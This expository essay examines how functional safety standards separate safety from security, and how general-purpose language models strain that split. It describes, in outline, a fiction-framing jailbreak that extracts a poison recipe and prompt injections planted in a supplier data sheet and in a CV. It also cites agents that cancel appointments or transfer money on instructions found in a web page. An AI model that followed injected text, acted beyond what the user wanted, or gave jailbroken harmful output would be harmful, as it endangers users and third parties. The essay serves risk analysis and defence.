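# Adversarial Users and the Separation of Functional Safety from Security

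## What do functional safety standards assume, and where do they put attackers?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly or failing in a safe way. These systems prevent accidents; examples include the controller that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor and the electronics that fire an airbag. Security is the protection of a system against deliberate, unauthorised or malicious action. Most industries give the two jobs to different people, who follow different standards. Safety engineers look for parts that wear out and mistakes in designs, while security engineers look for intruders.

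AI models that take requests in ordinary language strain the division between functional safety and security, because an authorized user can sometimes get harmful behaviour out of such a model just by typing. Two hypothetical systems illustrate the problem. A plant assistant is a language model that answers technicians' questions at a chemical plant and can request changes to reactor settings. A public chat assistant answers anyone who opens an account. Neither looks much like the equipment that safety standards were written for, so this section begins with that equipment and what the standards assume about it.

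### Hazards, faults and failure rates

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, publishes IEC 61508, the standard on which much of the field is based. Part 1 of the current edition is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Committees have adapted IEC 61508 for particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

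In this vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm covers injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, by the system safety specialist Peter Ladkin, describes how engineers apply these ideas. They identify the hazards, take the worst harm each could cause, and estimate how likely the hazard is and how likely it is to lead to that harm. Expected loss over all outcomes would be a better measure, but engineers can seldom work out the whole distribution, so they use the worst case as a cautious substitute. If the risk is unacceptable, they redesign the system or add a safety function to prevent the hazard or limit its effects. In a chemical reactor that gives off heat, a safety function might read the temperature sensors and, above a set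 temperature, shut off the inflow of chemicals and open a vent.

How reliable that function has to be follows from a division. Suppose the reactor overheats once a year, and the company can tolerate one overheating without protection in 500 years. Then:

probability of failure on demand ≤ tolerable frequency ÷ demand frequency = 0.002 per year ÷ 1 per year = 0.002

IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed about once a year or less, the target is a probability of dangerous failure each time it is needed, while for one in frequent or continuous use it is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

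| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's target of 0.002 falls in SIL 2. IEC also prohibits targets below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system. The hourly limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation. According to a note in the standard, these limits reflect what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and simpler ones may do better.

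These figures make most sense for random hardware faults, which are component failures that occur at unpredictable times but at a rate engineers can estimate. Engineers don't know when a particular relay will corrode, but they can use records from thousands of relays to count how many corrode each year. A designer can then combine such rates into a figure for the whole safety function. Adding a second relay helps because the two seldom fail together unless something damages both.

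A systematic fault is an error in specification, design or manufacture that causes a failure whenever its triggering conditions recur. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces an ISO text, distinguishes systematic failures from random ones on the grounds that a systematic failure happens with probability 1 under the right conditions. Suppose a programmer has written the reactor's trip temperature in Fahrenheit where the sensor reports Celsius. Every copy of the program contains the mistake, so a second controller running the same code adds no protection against it. The mistake does not appear or disappear with wear, and it remains until somebody changes the design.

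Estimating how often systematic faults will cause trouble requires knowing how many undiscovered faults remain and how often operation will create the conditions that trigger each one. Engineers rarely know either, and they normally repair the faults they do know about. IEC therefore concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified" and handles them by requiring rigorous development. A higher SIL requires more demanding methods for specifying, reviewing and testing the system. A developer who has met all the requirements may claim to have reached the target figure for the safety function.

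That last step is a convention. According to the standard, the requirements are based on industry experience and judgement. No measurement links a given review procedure to a given number of failures per hour. A SIL 3 claim for software is therefore mostly a claim about how people developed it. The convention has been good enough for systems whose behaviour a specification can define precisely.

Developers often gather this into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. For the reactor, the safety case would include the list of hazards, the SIL of each safety function, and the supporting component data and test records.

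### Three standards for one car

The car industry divides the work among its standards unusually finely. In a car that keeps itself in lane, for example, ISO 26262 applies if a steering sensor breaks or a software error corrupts its reading. The scope statement for the 2018 edition, in the catalogue of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), covers hazards that arise when safety-related electrical and electronic systems malfunction, alone or in interaction with each other.

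A camera may also fail to make out the lane markings in low sun, even when every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers this case. It deals with hazards from an inadequate specification or from the limits of sensors and algorithms. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a driver may come to trust the lane keeping and start reading messages.

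ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. More importantly here, it also excludes "feature abuse", which means deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A draft excerpted by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, gives the example of a driver who fits a substitute hand to the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checks for a real one.

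A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attackers. It defines an attacker as a person, group or organisation that carries out an attack path, which is a set of deliberate actions that bring a threat about. A safety engineer assesses risk by combining likelihood with severity, while ISO/SAE 21434 combines impact with attack feasibility, or how easy the actions are to carry out. Feasibility doesn't measure how often an attack will happen, since an easy attack may never happen and a difficult one may become common soon after somebody publishes instructions. A "cybersecurity case" records the result and, much like a safety case, is defined as a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable.

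The three standards fit together well, but none clearly covers the driver who fools the sensor with a substitute hand. ISO 26262 does not cover him because nothing in the car has malfunctioned, and ISO 21448 explicitly excludes him. An analyst could perhaps argue under ISO/SAE 21434 that he has compromised the integrity of a sensor reading, but he owns the car, has broken into nothing and wants no damage. He is an authorised user who deliberately defeats a safeguard through an input the designers gave him. Carmakers can tolerate this gap because fooling the sensor takes some effort and mostly endangers the people in and around one car. The equivalent user of a chat assistant is anyone who keeps rewording a request until it works.

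### Attackers in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 takes attackers into account, with good reason. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* explains that an intruder in a plant's control system can undermine a safety analysis in several ways. The intruder can create a hazard by letting extra chemicals into the reactor, make a known hazard far more frequent than the analysis allowed for, or disable the safety function by blocking its sensors or changing its program.

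The scope of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard and risk analysis, over all relevant phases of the system's life. Clause 7.4.2.3 requires them to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "fault conditions, reasonably foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised ...".

The standard covers attackers only briefly. If the hazard analysis finds that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, the same clause recommends a security threats analysis, and a note refers the reader to IEC 62443, a separate series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Clause 7.5.2.2 then recommends a vulnerability analysis to work out the security requirements, and also refers to IEC 62443. Both security analyses are recommendations ("should"), whereas finding the hazards is a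 requirement ("shall"). Clause 1.2(l) excludes precautions against unauthorised persons from the standard, and clause 1.2(m) excludes the requirements on security policies and services. Part 2, on hardware, has no clause on security. Part 3, on software, calls only for a component's safety manual to describe any security measures its developers have taken.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the version for process plants, goes further and requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. The assessment must describe the threats (including intentional attacks on hardware and programs), the likelihood and consequences of the resulting events, and the measures taken against them. The design must then be resilient against the risks identified. A note adds that the duty to do the assessment may fall on the plant's owner, because the owner, not the supplier, usually knows and controls the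 conditions at the system's boundary.

Ladkin doubts that either standard's security clauses are enough. His chapter lists weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants in a 2015 report: operators charging their phones from control room computers, unchanged default passwords, and undocumented internet connections. He concludes that the clauses would not have eliminated any of them. He leaves the item-by-item check to the reader, so this is more an expert's judgement than a demonstration. But his main reason is easy to verify for IEC 61508, which requires analyses and documents but no protective action.

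Practitioners have different preferences about how much a safety standard should say about security. On a mailing list for system safety, Andrew Banks praised ISO 26262 for requiring engineers to consider security without going into more detail. Thomas (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, replied that this seemed satisfactory for a safety standard but leaves developers and assessors searching for an approved method.

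The next edition keeps this arrangement. A draft for voting, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets its own binding rules on malevolent action only for the hazard and risk analysis. It adds that if a cybersecurity assessment has found a foreseeable risk, protective measures are essential in every relevant phase of development and use. The published summary of the later text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), repeats the limit but leaves out the statement about protective measures. Voting on that text closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027.

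### The security environment

Safety engineers who leave attacks to security specialists need to know what they may assume about security. Both the draft and the later summary refer them to IEC TR 63069, a technical report that gives non-binding guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. IEC published it in 2019 as *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation: Framework for functional safety and security*. The report describes a safety domain and a security domain, each consisting of the activities that assigned people carry out under that domain's standard. It places a security environment between the two, which it defines as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective".

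*IEC TR 63069* (Ladkin, 2019) reconstructs a procedure in which security specialists assess the threats and choose countermeasures, which together make up the security environment. Safety engineers then do their own risk analysis, assuming that cybersecurity is assured, and the rest of the development builds on the result.

The OPC Foundation, which publishes protocols for exchanging data between industrial machines, also has a specification that covers only functional safety. It requires a security environment around the finished installation, but the compliance tests don't cover security because the underlying mechanisms are presumed to provide it.

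Ladkin objects that the assumption is too strong. *"Protected" Environments* (Ladkin, 2018) gives the example of a control computer in one building and the turbine it controls in another, connected by cables and a repeater or two. Engineers who are allowed to assume a security environment will protect the messages with a cyclic redundancy check, a short number calculated from each message that reveals accidental corruption, but they will see no need for encryption. An employee with access to a repeater can then intercept a message, change it, and recalculate the number to match, so the check will not detect the change.

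He also asked the list's members whether they knew of a real civilian system with such an impenetrable environment. He argued that if there are few, a document that ought to reflect the state of the art should not be based on such an environment.

Ladkin finds no step in the report at which anyone has to check that the security assessment was complete, so a threat missing from it is also missing from the safety analysis. A defender of the definition could argue that it requires only effective measures, not impenetrability, and that all engineering relies on assumptions that others must satisfy, as when electrical designers assume a stable power supply. But a designer who depends on the supply will specify its limits and have them checked. Ladkin prefers the approach of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which ties a security environment to an explicit list of threats and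 the agents behind them. Safety engineers can then see what lies outside the list and can no longer simply assume that security is assured. Ladkin made these points shortly before publication, but the published version kept the definition he quoted, and Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, still calls the notion "overly-strong".

His employee at the repeater is a familiar kind of attacker. IEC itself reproduces a definition of "inside attack" from the security standards: an attack by someone with authorised access who uses it in a way that those who granted it did not approve. Security engineers have long known about insiders. The difficulty arises in the handover, when the safety team assumes that an insider on the security team's list has already been dealt with.

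### Triton

In 2017 the boundary failed at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia when attackers compromised its safety controllers, whose only task was to shut the process down if it became dangerous. The attackers got into the plant's network and reached a workstation that engineers use to program the Triconex controllers. From there they loaded malicious software, since known as Triton or Trisis, into the controllers. The security company SEQRED, in its glossary entry *functional safety*, cites the case as proof that an attack on a safety controller could prevent the proper response to a physical hazard.

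No explosion followed. Some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and went into their safe state, which stopped the plant and led to the discovery of the intrusion. That was fortunate, but it was also functional safety design working as intended, since a controller that stops the process when it detects an inconsistency protects people whatever the cause. The figures behind the controllers' integrity level were much less useful. A Triconex controller has three processors that vote on every output, which copes very well with the random failure of one processor but offers no protection when an intruder changes the program that all three run.

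Still, the Triton attackers had to break in. They got from outside into the plant's network and from there to the engineering workstation, and a better defence might have stopped them at either step. Investigators could later identify where the defences had failed, and other plants could strengthen theirs in the same places. Triton is strong evidence against assuming that a plant is secure, but much weaker evidence against keeping safety and security as separate disciplines.

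### What separate assurance depends on

Assuring functional safety and security separately is workable in conventional plant because three conditions usually hold there. The clauses and scopes above rely on all three, though no standard lists them together.

An attacker must cross a boundary to affect the safety function. For the reactor, that boundary may be a locked cabinet, a network gateway or the password on an engineering workstation. The security team then has a definite boundary to defend, and the safety team can assume that inputs from inside it are not malicious. Even Ladkin's employee has to tamper with a repeater, which is not part of the plant's ordinary use.

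The system also has a defined function. The reactor's safety function does nothing except close one valve and open another when the temperature exceeds a stated limit. Engineers can therefore specify correct behaviour, identify which departures from it are dangerous, and test for them. Without a defined function, they could not tell whether their list of dangerous failures was complete, and they could not set a SIL target.

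Finally, the standards assume that inputs inside the boundary follow a known operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. For example, temperatures in a reactor vary within familiar ranges, and overheating happens about once a year. While the profile holds, past operation is a fair guide to the future, and tests drawn from the same distribution provide useful evidence. Ladkin's chapter describes an intruder who changes the profile by overheating the reactor every day. This may shorten the reactor's working life enough to invalidate the safety analysis, although no component was defective to begin with. The safety function would also face 365 demands a year where its designers expected one, far outside the range for which they set its SIL 2 target.

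Both assistants run on a general-purpose model, which is an AI model that accepts open-ended requests and was not built for one defined function. An adaptive user tries to get a forbidden result by changing each input based on the model's last response. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a user of the public chat assistant asks for a poison recipe and is refused, then gets it by asking for a scene from a novel in which a chemist explains the recipe. Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a technician might open a supplier's data sheet to find a part number, and a sentence buried in the file might lead the plant assistant to request a higher reactor temperature.

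## Why does a general-purpose model blur the line between user and attacker?

Suppose the plant assistant runs on a tablet in the control room. Technicians log in with a company account and ask it about procedures, alarms and spare parts. It can open manuals and suppliers' documents. It can also ask the shift supervisor to approve a change to a reactor setting with one tap. The reactor still has its shutdown function, which uses its own temperature sensors and no language model. The public chat assistant has no supervisor or plant, but its developer has trained it to refuse some requests, such as those for poison recipes.

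Assuring safety and security separately depended on three conditions: an attacker had to cross a boundary, the system had a defined function, and inputs inside the boundary followed a known profile. The plant assistant meets these conditions only in part, and the public chat assistant hardly meets them.

### The boundary and the function

A saboteur has to break into a reactor before he can damage it, but someone who wants a poison recipe from a chat assistant only has to open an account, as the developer invited him to, and type a request. He has the same permissions as every other customer and never exceeds them. Access control can't help, because every customer needs permission to type in order to use the product.

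The plant assistant largely presents the familiar security problem of insiders, since the company knows its technicians by name, has trained them and can dismiss them. The chat assistant, however, is open to anyone with an email address. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that trained pilots and operators run many critical systems, which are not designed for the untrained public. Guidance on human factors also focuses on trained operators. The developer of a public assistant has to account for people who use it in ways nobody planned, including some who are malicious, though most are not.

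Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why an open-ended function causes trouble. They divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. These steps all depend on knowing where the system will operate. A general-purpose model goes into many different products, so its developer can't complete these steps, and the work passes to whoever builds each product.

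The plant assistant's builder can do much of that work, because the reactor has known limits and the assistant can request changes to only so many settings. Nobody can list the equivalent limits and requests for the chat assistant, which may help with a tax return and then with chemistry homework. Experience in aviation suggests how much this gap matters. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, investigators have traced all modern aircraft failures to the fifth step, the check on the requirements, rather than to a failure to verify that the system met them. They recommend that AI developers work through a range of representative applications in detail, which would help but can't show that the range is complete.

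### One stream of text

The third condition concerned the inputs, and the problem here is how language models process them. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, compared this problem with the older one of SQL injection.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written web application takes whatever a visitor types into a name field and pastes it into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as SQL, whatever characters it contains. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

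A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of any opened file as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all of them together. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and when the recruiter uploads the file as usual, the model may follow that instruction.

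Developers can mark which passages are data and train a model to give its instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. David C says such techniques can make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction that the technology itself doesn't make. He therefore suspects that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on his behalf. Because this argument rests on how the models work, it gives good reason to doubt that training alone can guarantee the separation of instructions from data, but it doesn't establish how rarely a well-trained model might fail.

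For the safety engineer, this means that an attack can be a well-formed input. The usual checks look for out-of-range values and corrupted messages, so they would not flag "Set the reactor to 95 °C before adding the catalyst", which is correct English and resembles sentences in many genuine documents. The plant can't rely on blocking a list of suspicious phrases either, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase, as David C warns. Technicians' questions may well settle into a familiar profile after a year or so of use, but that profile offers little protection against a sentence that somebody has chosen for its effect.

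### Who is typing?

Most people who come to harm through a chat assistant, or cause harm with it, don't resemble the attacker in a security standard. An amended complaint against OpenAI, published by Tech Justice Law Project (2025), concerns Allan Brooks, who had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. His lawyers say he had no diagnosis of mental illness and lived a normal life until May 2025. They blame what followed on a conversation that began when he asked for a simple explanation of the term pi, so if their account is right, he met the hazard through ordinary use.

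Curious users push the system a little further. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that people sometimes give a system adversarial inputs merely for amusement, and cites Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users led into posting abuse in 2016. Persistent users are even harder to classify. A nurse who rewords a question about a fatal dose after the assistant refuses it does what a poisoner would do. The technician with a supplier's file and the recruiter with the CV both bring in someone else's instructions without knowing it.

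One person can also be several of these kinds of user at once. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit about a man who allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about a woman and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. The plaintiff says the chatbot had also fed his delusions. If so, he was a vulnerable user and a dangerous one in the same conversations.

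A model can judge a user's intent only from the words it receives, which are a poor guide. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that opens with "Tell me how to". Neither prompt mentions hurting anyone. The model apparently inferred intent from little more than phrasing, which a malicious user can change in seconds.

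*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically, running 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set contained a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had comparable average safety, but GPT-5.4 more often stayed safe across all three versions of a task. Slightly rewording an ambiguous prompt could also turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

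Models were less consistently safe on requests to explain or troubleshoot something than on requests for a plan or procedure. This is a problem for the plant assistant, which spends most of its time explaining and troubleshooting. The exact scores should be read with some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and both were among the models tested. Four human annotators checked the prompts and agreed almost unanimously on the intent behind each version, but they could compare three versions side by side, which made the intent easier to judge than it is for a model that receives only one.

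### Filing two harmful exchanges

Two exchanges show what happens when engineers try to classify such events as either safety or security failures. In the first, a technician asks the plant assistant to prepare the reactor for a new catalyst. The assistant finds the sentence about 95 °C in the supplier's data sheet and requests that temperature, although the limit for this batch is 80 °C. The supervisor taps "approve" out of habit and the reactor overheats. The file, the request and the overheating would be the same whether the supplier wrote the sentence for a different reactor, where it is correct, or somebody inserted it to damage the plant.

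In the second exchange, the chat assistant refuses to give a poison recipe and then supplies it as a scene in a novel. A novelist, a bored student and a poisoner could all type the same two messages. The student might try the recipe and accidentally kill somebody.

| Category | Plant assistant and the data sheet | Chat assistant and the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Fits poorly: no part broke, and no specification listed the sentences to obey | Fits partly: the developer meant the model to refuse, and the same wording may well work again |
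| Performance limit | Fits: the model can't reliably tell an instruction from a description | Fits: the refusal training did not extend to this phrasing |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Does not fit: the technician used the assistant as intended | Fits the student, and less clearly the poisoner, who violates the intended use on purpose |
| Attack | Fits only if somebody planted the sentence | Fits the poisoner, although he broke into nothing |

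Whether the data sheet case counts as a performance limit or an attack depends on who wrote one sentence, possibly years earlier and at another company. Car engineers face a similar choice. The scope of ISO 21448, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, includes back-office messages that affect a vehicle's decisions but excludes cybersecurity threats, so the sender's purpose can decide which team handles a message. At the plant, both teams could miss the file because the security team sees a valid document from an approved supplier, and the safety team assumes a security environment and treats the document as genuine.

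The recipe leaves a different gap. A safety standard modelled on ISO 21448 would exclude the poisoner because he deliberately abuses the product. A conventional security team would find no stolen data, altered software or interrupted service. Makers of kitchen knives aren't blamed for a similar gap, because a knife has no safeguard that is supposed to recognise a murderer. The assistant's developer has trained it to refuse such requests, so somebody has to account for the failure when it answers one.

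The death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, led to a dispute of this kind. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to take his own life. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists strict products liability and negligence among the claims, which treat the death as the result of a defective product or careless design. That week the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that some of its safeguards might not take effect in longer conversations, which an engineer would call a performance limit.

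In its November answer to the suit, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the death at least in part to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*, the company also argued that he had broken the terms of use by circumventing its protective measures, which comes close to calling him an attacker.

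Lawyers plead every alternative they can, so the list doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular view of the engineering. The word "unforeseeable" is still hard to accept. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to direct people to crisis hotlines, and *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the company said in its defence that the chatbot had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. A company that builds such a response has foreseen that people in distress will use its product. Testing can help to answer the separate question of whether it could have foreseen that he would get past the response.

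### Is intent the right dividing line?

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) support separating the two, defining AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attack. In their example, which resembles Ladkin's repeater, a checksum is enough to detect errors from noise on a line, but detecting deliberate tampering requires a code made with a secret key. Because accidents and attacks need different tools and specialists, Lin and colleagues expect funders and regulators to make better decisions when they know which they are dealing with.

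This is convincing for messages but much less so for chatbots. In their own overview of chatbots, Lin and colleagues put avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and defending against jailbreaks under security, but the poison recipe belongs under both. They accept that misuse often falls where the two fields overlap, and they end by calling for unified risk management.

Chinese engineers use the word *anquan* for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) argues for distinguishing the two. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of an automated vehicle whose safety case rests on the claim that the vehicle has a countermeasure for every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker could defeat that claim by bypassing the signature check on software updates and changing a threshold in the vehicle's perception system. Reviewers who use *anquan*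 for both concepts may ask whether the list of hazards is complete but never ask for a threat model. Zhao concludes that engineers have to separate the concepts before they can study how they interact.

That is a good argument for keeping two words, but it doesn't provide a way to sort prompts. Zhao's attacker has to get past a signature check, while the chat assistant's user faces no such barrier. Zhao also adopts a second test from Bloomfield and Rushby, who class harm that a system does to its environment as a safety matter and harm that the environment does to the system as a security matter. For conventional industrial equipment, this test usually gives the same result as the test of intent. For the poisoner, the results differ. His intent makes the event a security failure, but by the direction of the harm it looks like a safety failure, since the victim is outside the system and the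 model is undamaged.

Qi and colleagues would add that the refusal safeguard is itself part of the system, so anyone who breaks it has caused a security failure even if the recipe turns out to be useless. But they worry less about classification than about one of the two fields being forgotten. They searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices in 2014, although manufacturers already had to manage safety risks. They propose considering both accidents and adversaries explicitly in a single risk management process, whatever they are called.

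Qi and colleagues still want separate test results for accidents and attacks. A safeguard that a determined jailbreaker can defeat may prevent many accidental harms, and a single pass or fail result would hide that. So their position is closer to Lin and Zhao's than the papers' titles suggest. All of them want specialists from safety and security to work on the same system without confusing their methods.

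*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), written for the chip company NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, goes further. It defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and for most of the paper it uses "safety" and "security" interchangeably. Its examples come from agentic systems, in which a model plans and acts through software tools. One assistant, told to plan someone's day efficiently, cancels a doctor's appointment. Another transfers money because a web page contained an instruction to do so. Although both assistants take a harmful action that the user never wanted, the first failure calls for a better understanding of what the user meant, and the second for a defence against whoever wrote the page. A team that uses one word for both problems could easily work on only one of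 them. The paper also holds that safety and security are clearly separate for a model in isolation. The poison recipe is a counterexample, since the chat assistant needed no tools to produce it.

The distinction therefore works better for sorting questions than for sorting inputs. The safety team should ask how often data sheets written in good faith contain a sentence like the one about 95 °C, and the security team should ask what someone could achieve by planting one. Both questions concern the same file, so neither team can leave it to the other.

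### Intent after the event

Knowing the intent is still useful after an incident. If the supplier wrote the sentence for another reactor, the plant needs a corrected data sheet and should check that supplier's other documents. If an attacker inserted it, the plant should call the police and look for other tampering. A fixed limit of 80 °C on the temperature the assistant can request would have prevented the overheating in both cases, and its designer doesn't need to know which one to expect.

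OpenAI has moved some way towards this approach in its training. Yuan and colleagues describe a method that scores the model's answer instead of sorting prompts into those to answer and those to refuse. The reward multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for following the safety policy, each between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made answers to ambiguous prompts safer without making answers to malicious ones noticeably less safe. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to an ambiguous request were often unsafe even without practical steps. Models that recast the request as a safer task and helped with that gave unsafe answers much less often.

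Under OpenAI's policy, intent matters only when a user reveals a plan to do harm. A user who says that he wants to blow up a building gets a refusal, even if the information he asks for would otherwise be allowed. This caution is sensible, but it only catches people who announce their plans. A user's silence about intent doesn't show whether he is an attacker.

The right response also depends on who the user is. In the stalking case, OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that it had suspended the relevant accounts, which is what a victim of harassment would want. A person in despair who rewords a question needs somebody to talk to, and suspending their account may leave them worse off. The man in the stalking lawsuit may have needed both a suspension and somebody to talk to.

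Responsibility is harder to settle. Qi and colleagues explain that an American company that built no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes. If it followed best practice and users bypassed the safeguards, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link. This seems fair when the user is a poisoner but much less fair when he is a distressed teenager. It also gives developers a motive to describe every failed safeguard as circumvented. A bypass shows only that the safeguard failed, so to judge the user's share of the blame, a court also needs evidence of what he knew, what he wanted and what state he was in.

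Intent also affects what is likely to happen after the plant blocks the sentence about 95 °C. A saboteur will look for another wording that gets through, but a supplier who made an honest mistake will not. Engineers can estimate how often honest mistakes will recur by counting them in past documents, but that count is of very little use for predicting sabotage, because a saboteur will choose whichever sentence still works.

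## What happens to a failure probability when someone chooses the inputs?

Besides counting past mistakes, engineers can estimate a failure probability by testing the system. Suppose the reactor's shutdown function fails on each demand with probability p, and one demand has no effect on the next. The chance that it survives n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers therefore make the test long enough that a bad system would very rarely pass it by luck. If α is the largest chance of such luck that they will accept, they need

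(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and α = 0.01, n is 4,603. A system that passes 4,603 demands without a failure has a failure probability below 0.001 at 99% confidence, which means a worse system would pass such a test at most once in 100 tries. The reactor's SIL 2 target of 0.002 needs 2,301 demands. At one overheating a year, that many real demands would take more than two thousand years, so the engineers have to simulate them.

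Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe an electricity company that volunteered to show a regulator that the software protecting a nuclear reactor would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The company planned to run 5,000 demands without a failure on a simulator that both sides accepted as statistically representative. If one had failed, the company would have had to repair the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright argue that the new test should take the earlier failure into account. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, for example, their method requires another 5,635 demands without a failure.

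Littlewood and Wright point out that passing the test with 99% confidence still leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is above 0.001, possibly far above it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that n hours without a failure, and no other information, give only about even odds of another n hours without one. Aircraft engineers can predict a longer period without failure because they also examine the design. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand machine learning systems well enough to do this, so the developer of a chat assistant has to rely more heavily on tests.

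### What the calculation assumes

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions for using this calculation. Demands must be independent, the probability of failure must stay constant, and the testers must notice every failure. Future inputs must also have the same distribution as the test inputs, which the paper says means identical, not merely similar.

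Some of these conditions are manageable for a chat assistant. The answer to a user's thirtieth message depends on the previous 29, but Ladkin and Littlewood allow engineers to treat everything between two resets as a single input, so a whole conversation could count as one demand. Noticing every failure is harder. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated harmful requests without changing them. The requests' measured success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when another language model graded the answers. Developers also update their models often, and every update changes the system they tested.

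Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the whole approach for most software. One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times in a row and then fails because a counter overflows, so its record gives a great deal of false confidence. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples break the model's conditions and so can't refute it. He is right about the mathematics, but the practical worry remains, because an engineer who sees 65,535 successes may not know about the counter.

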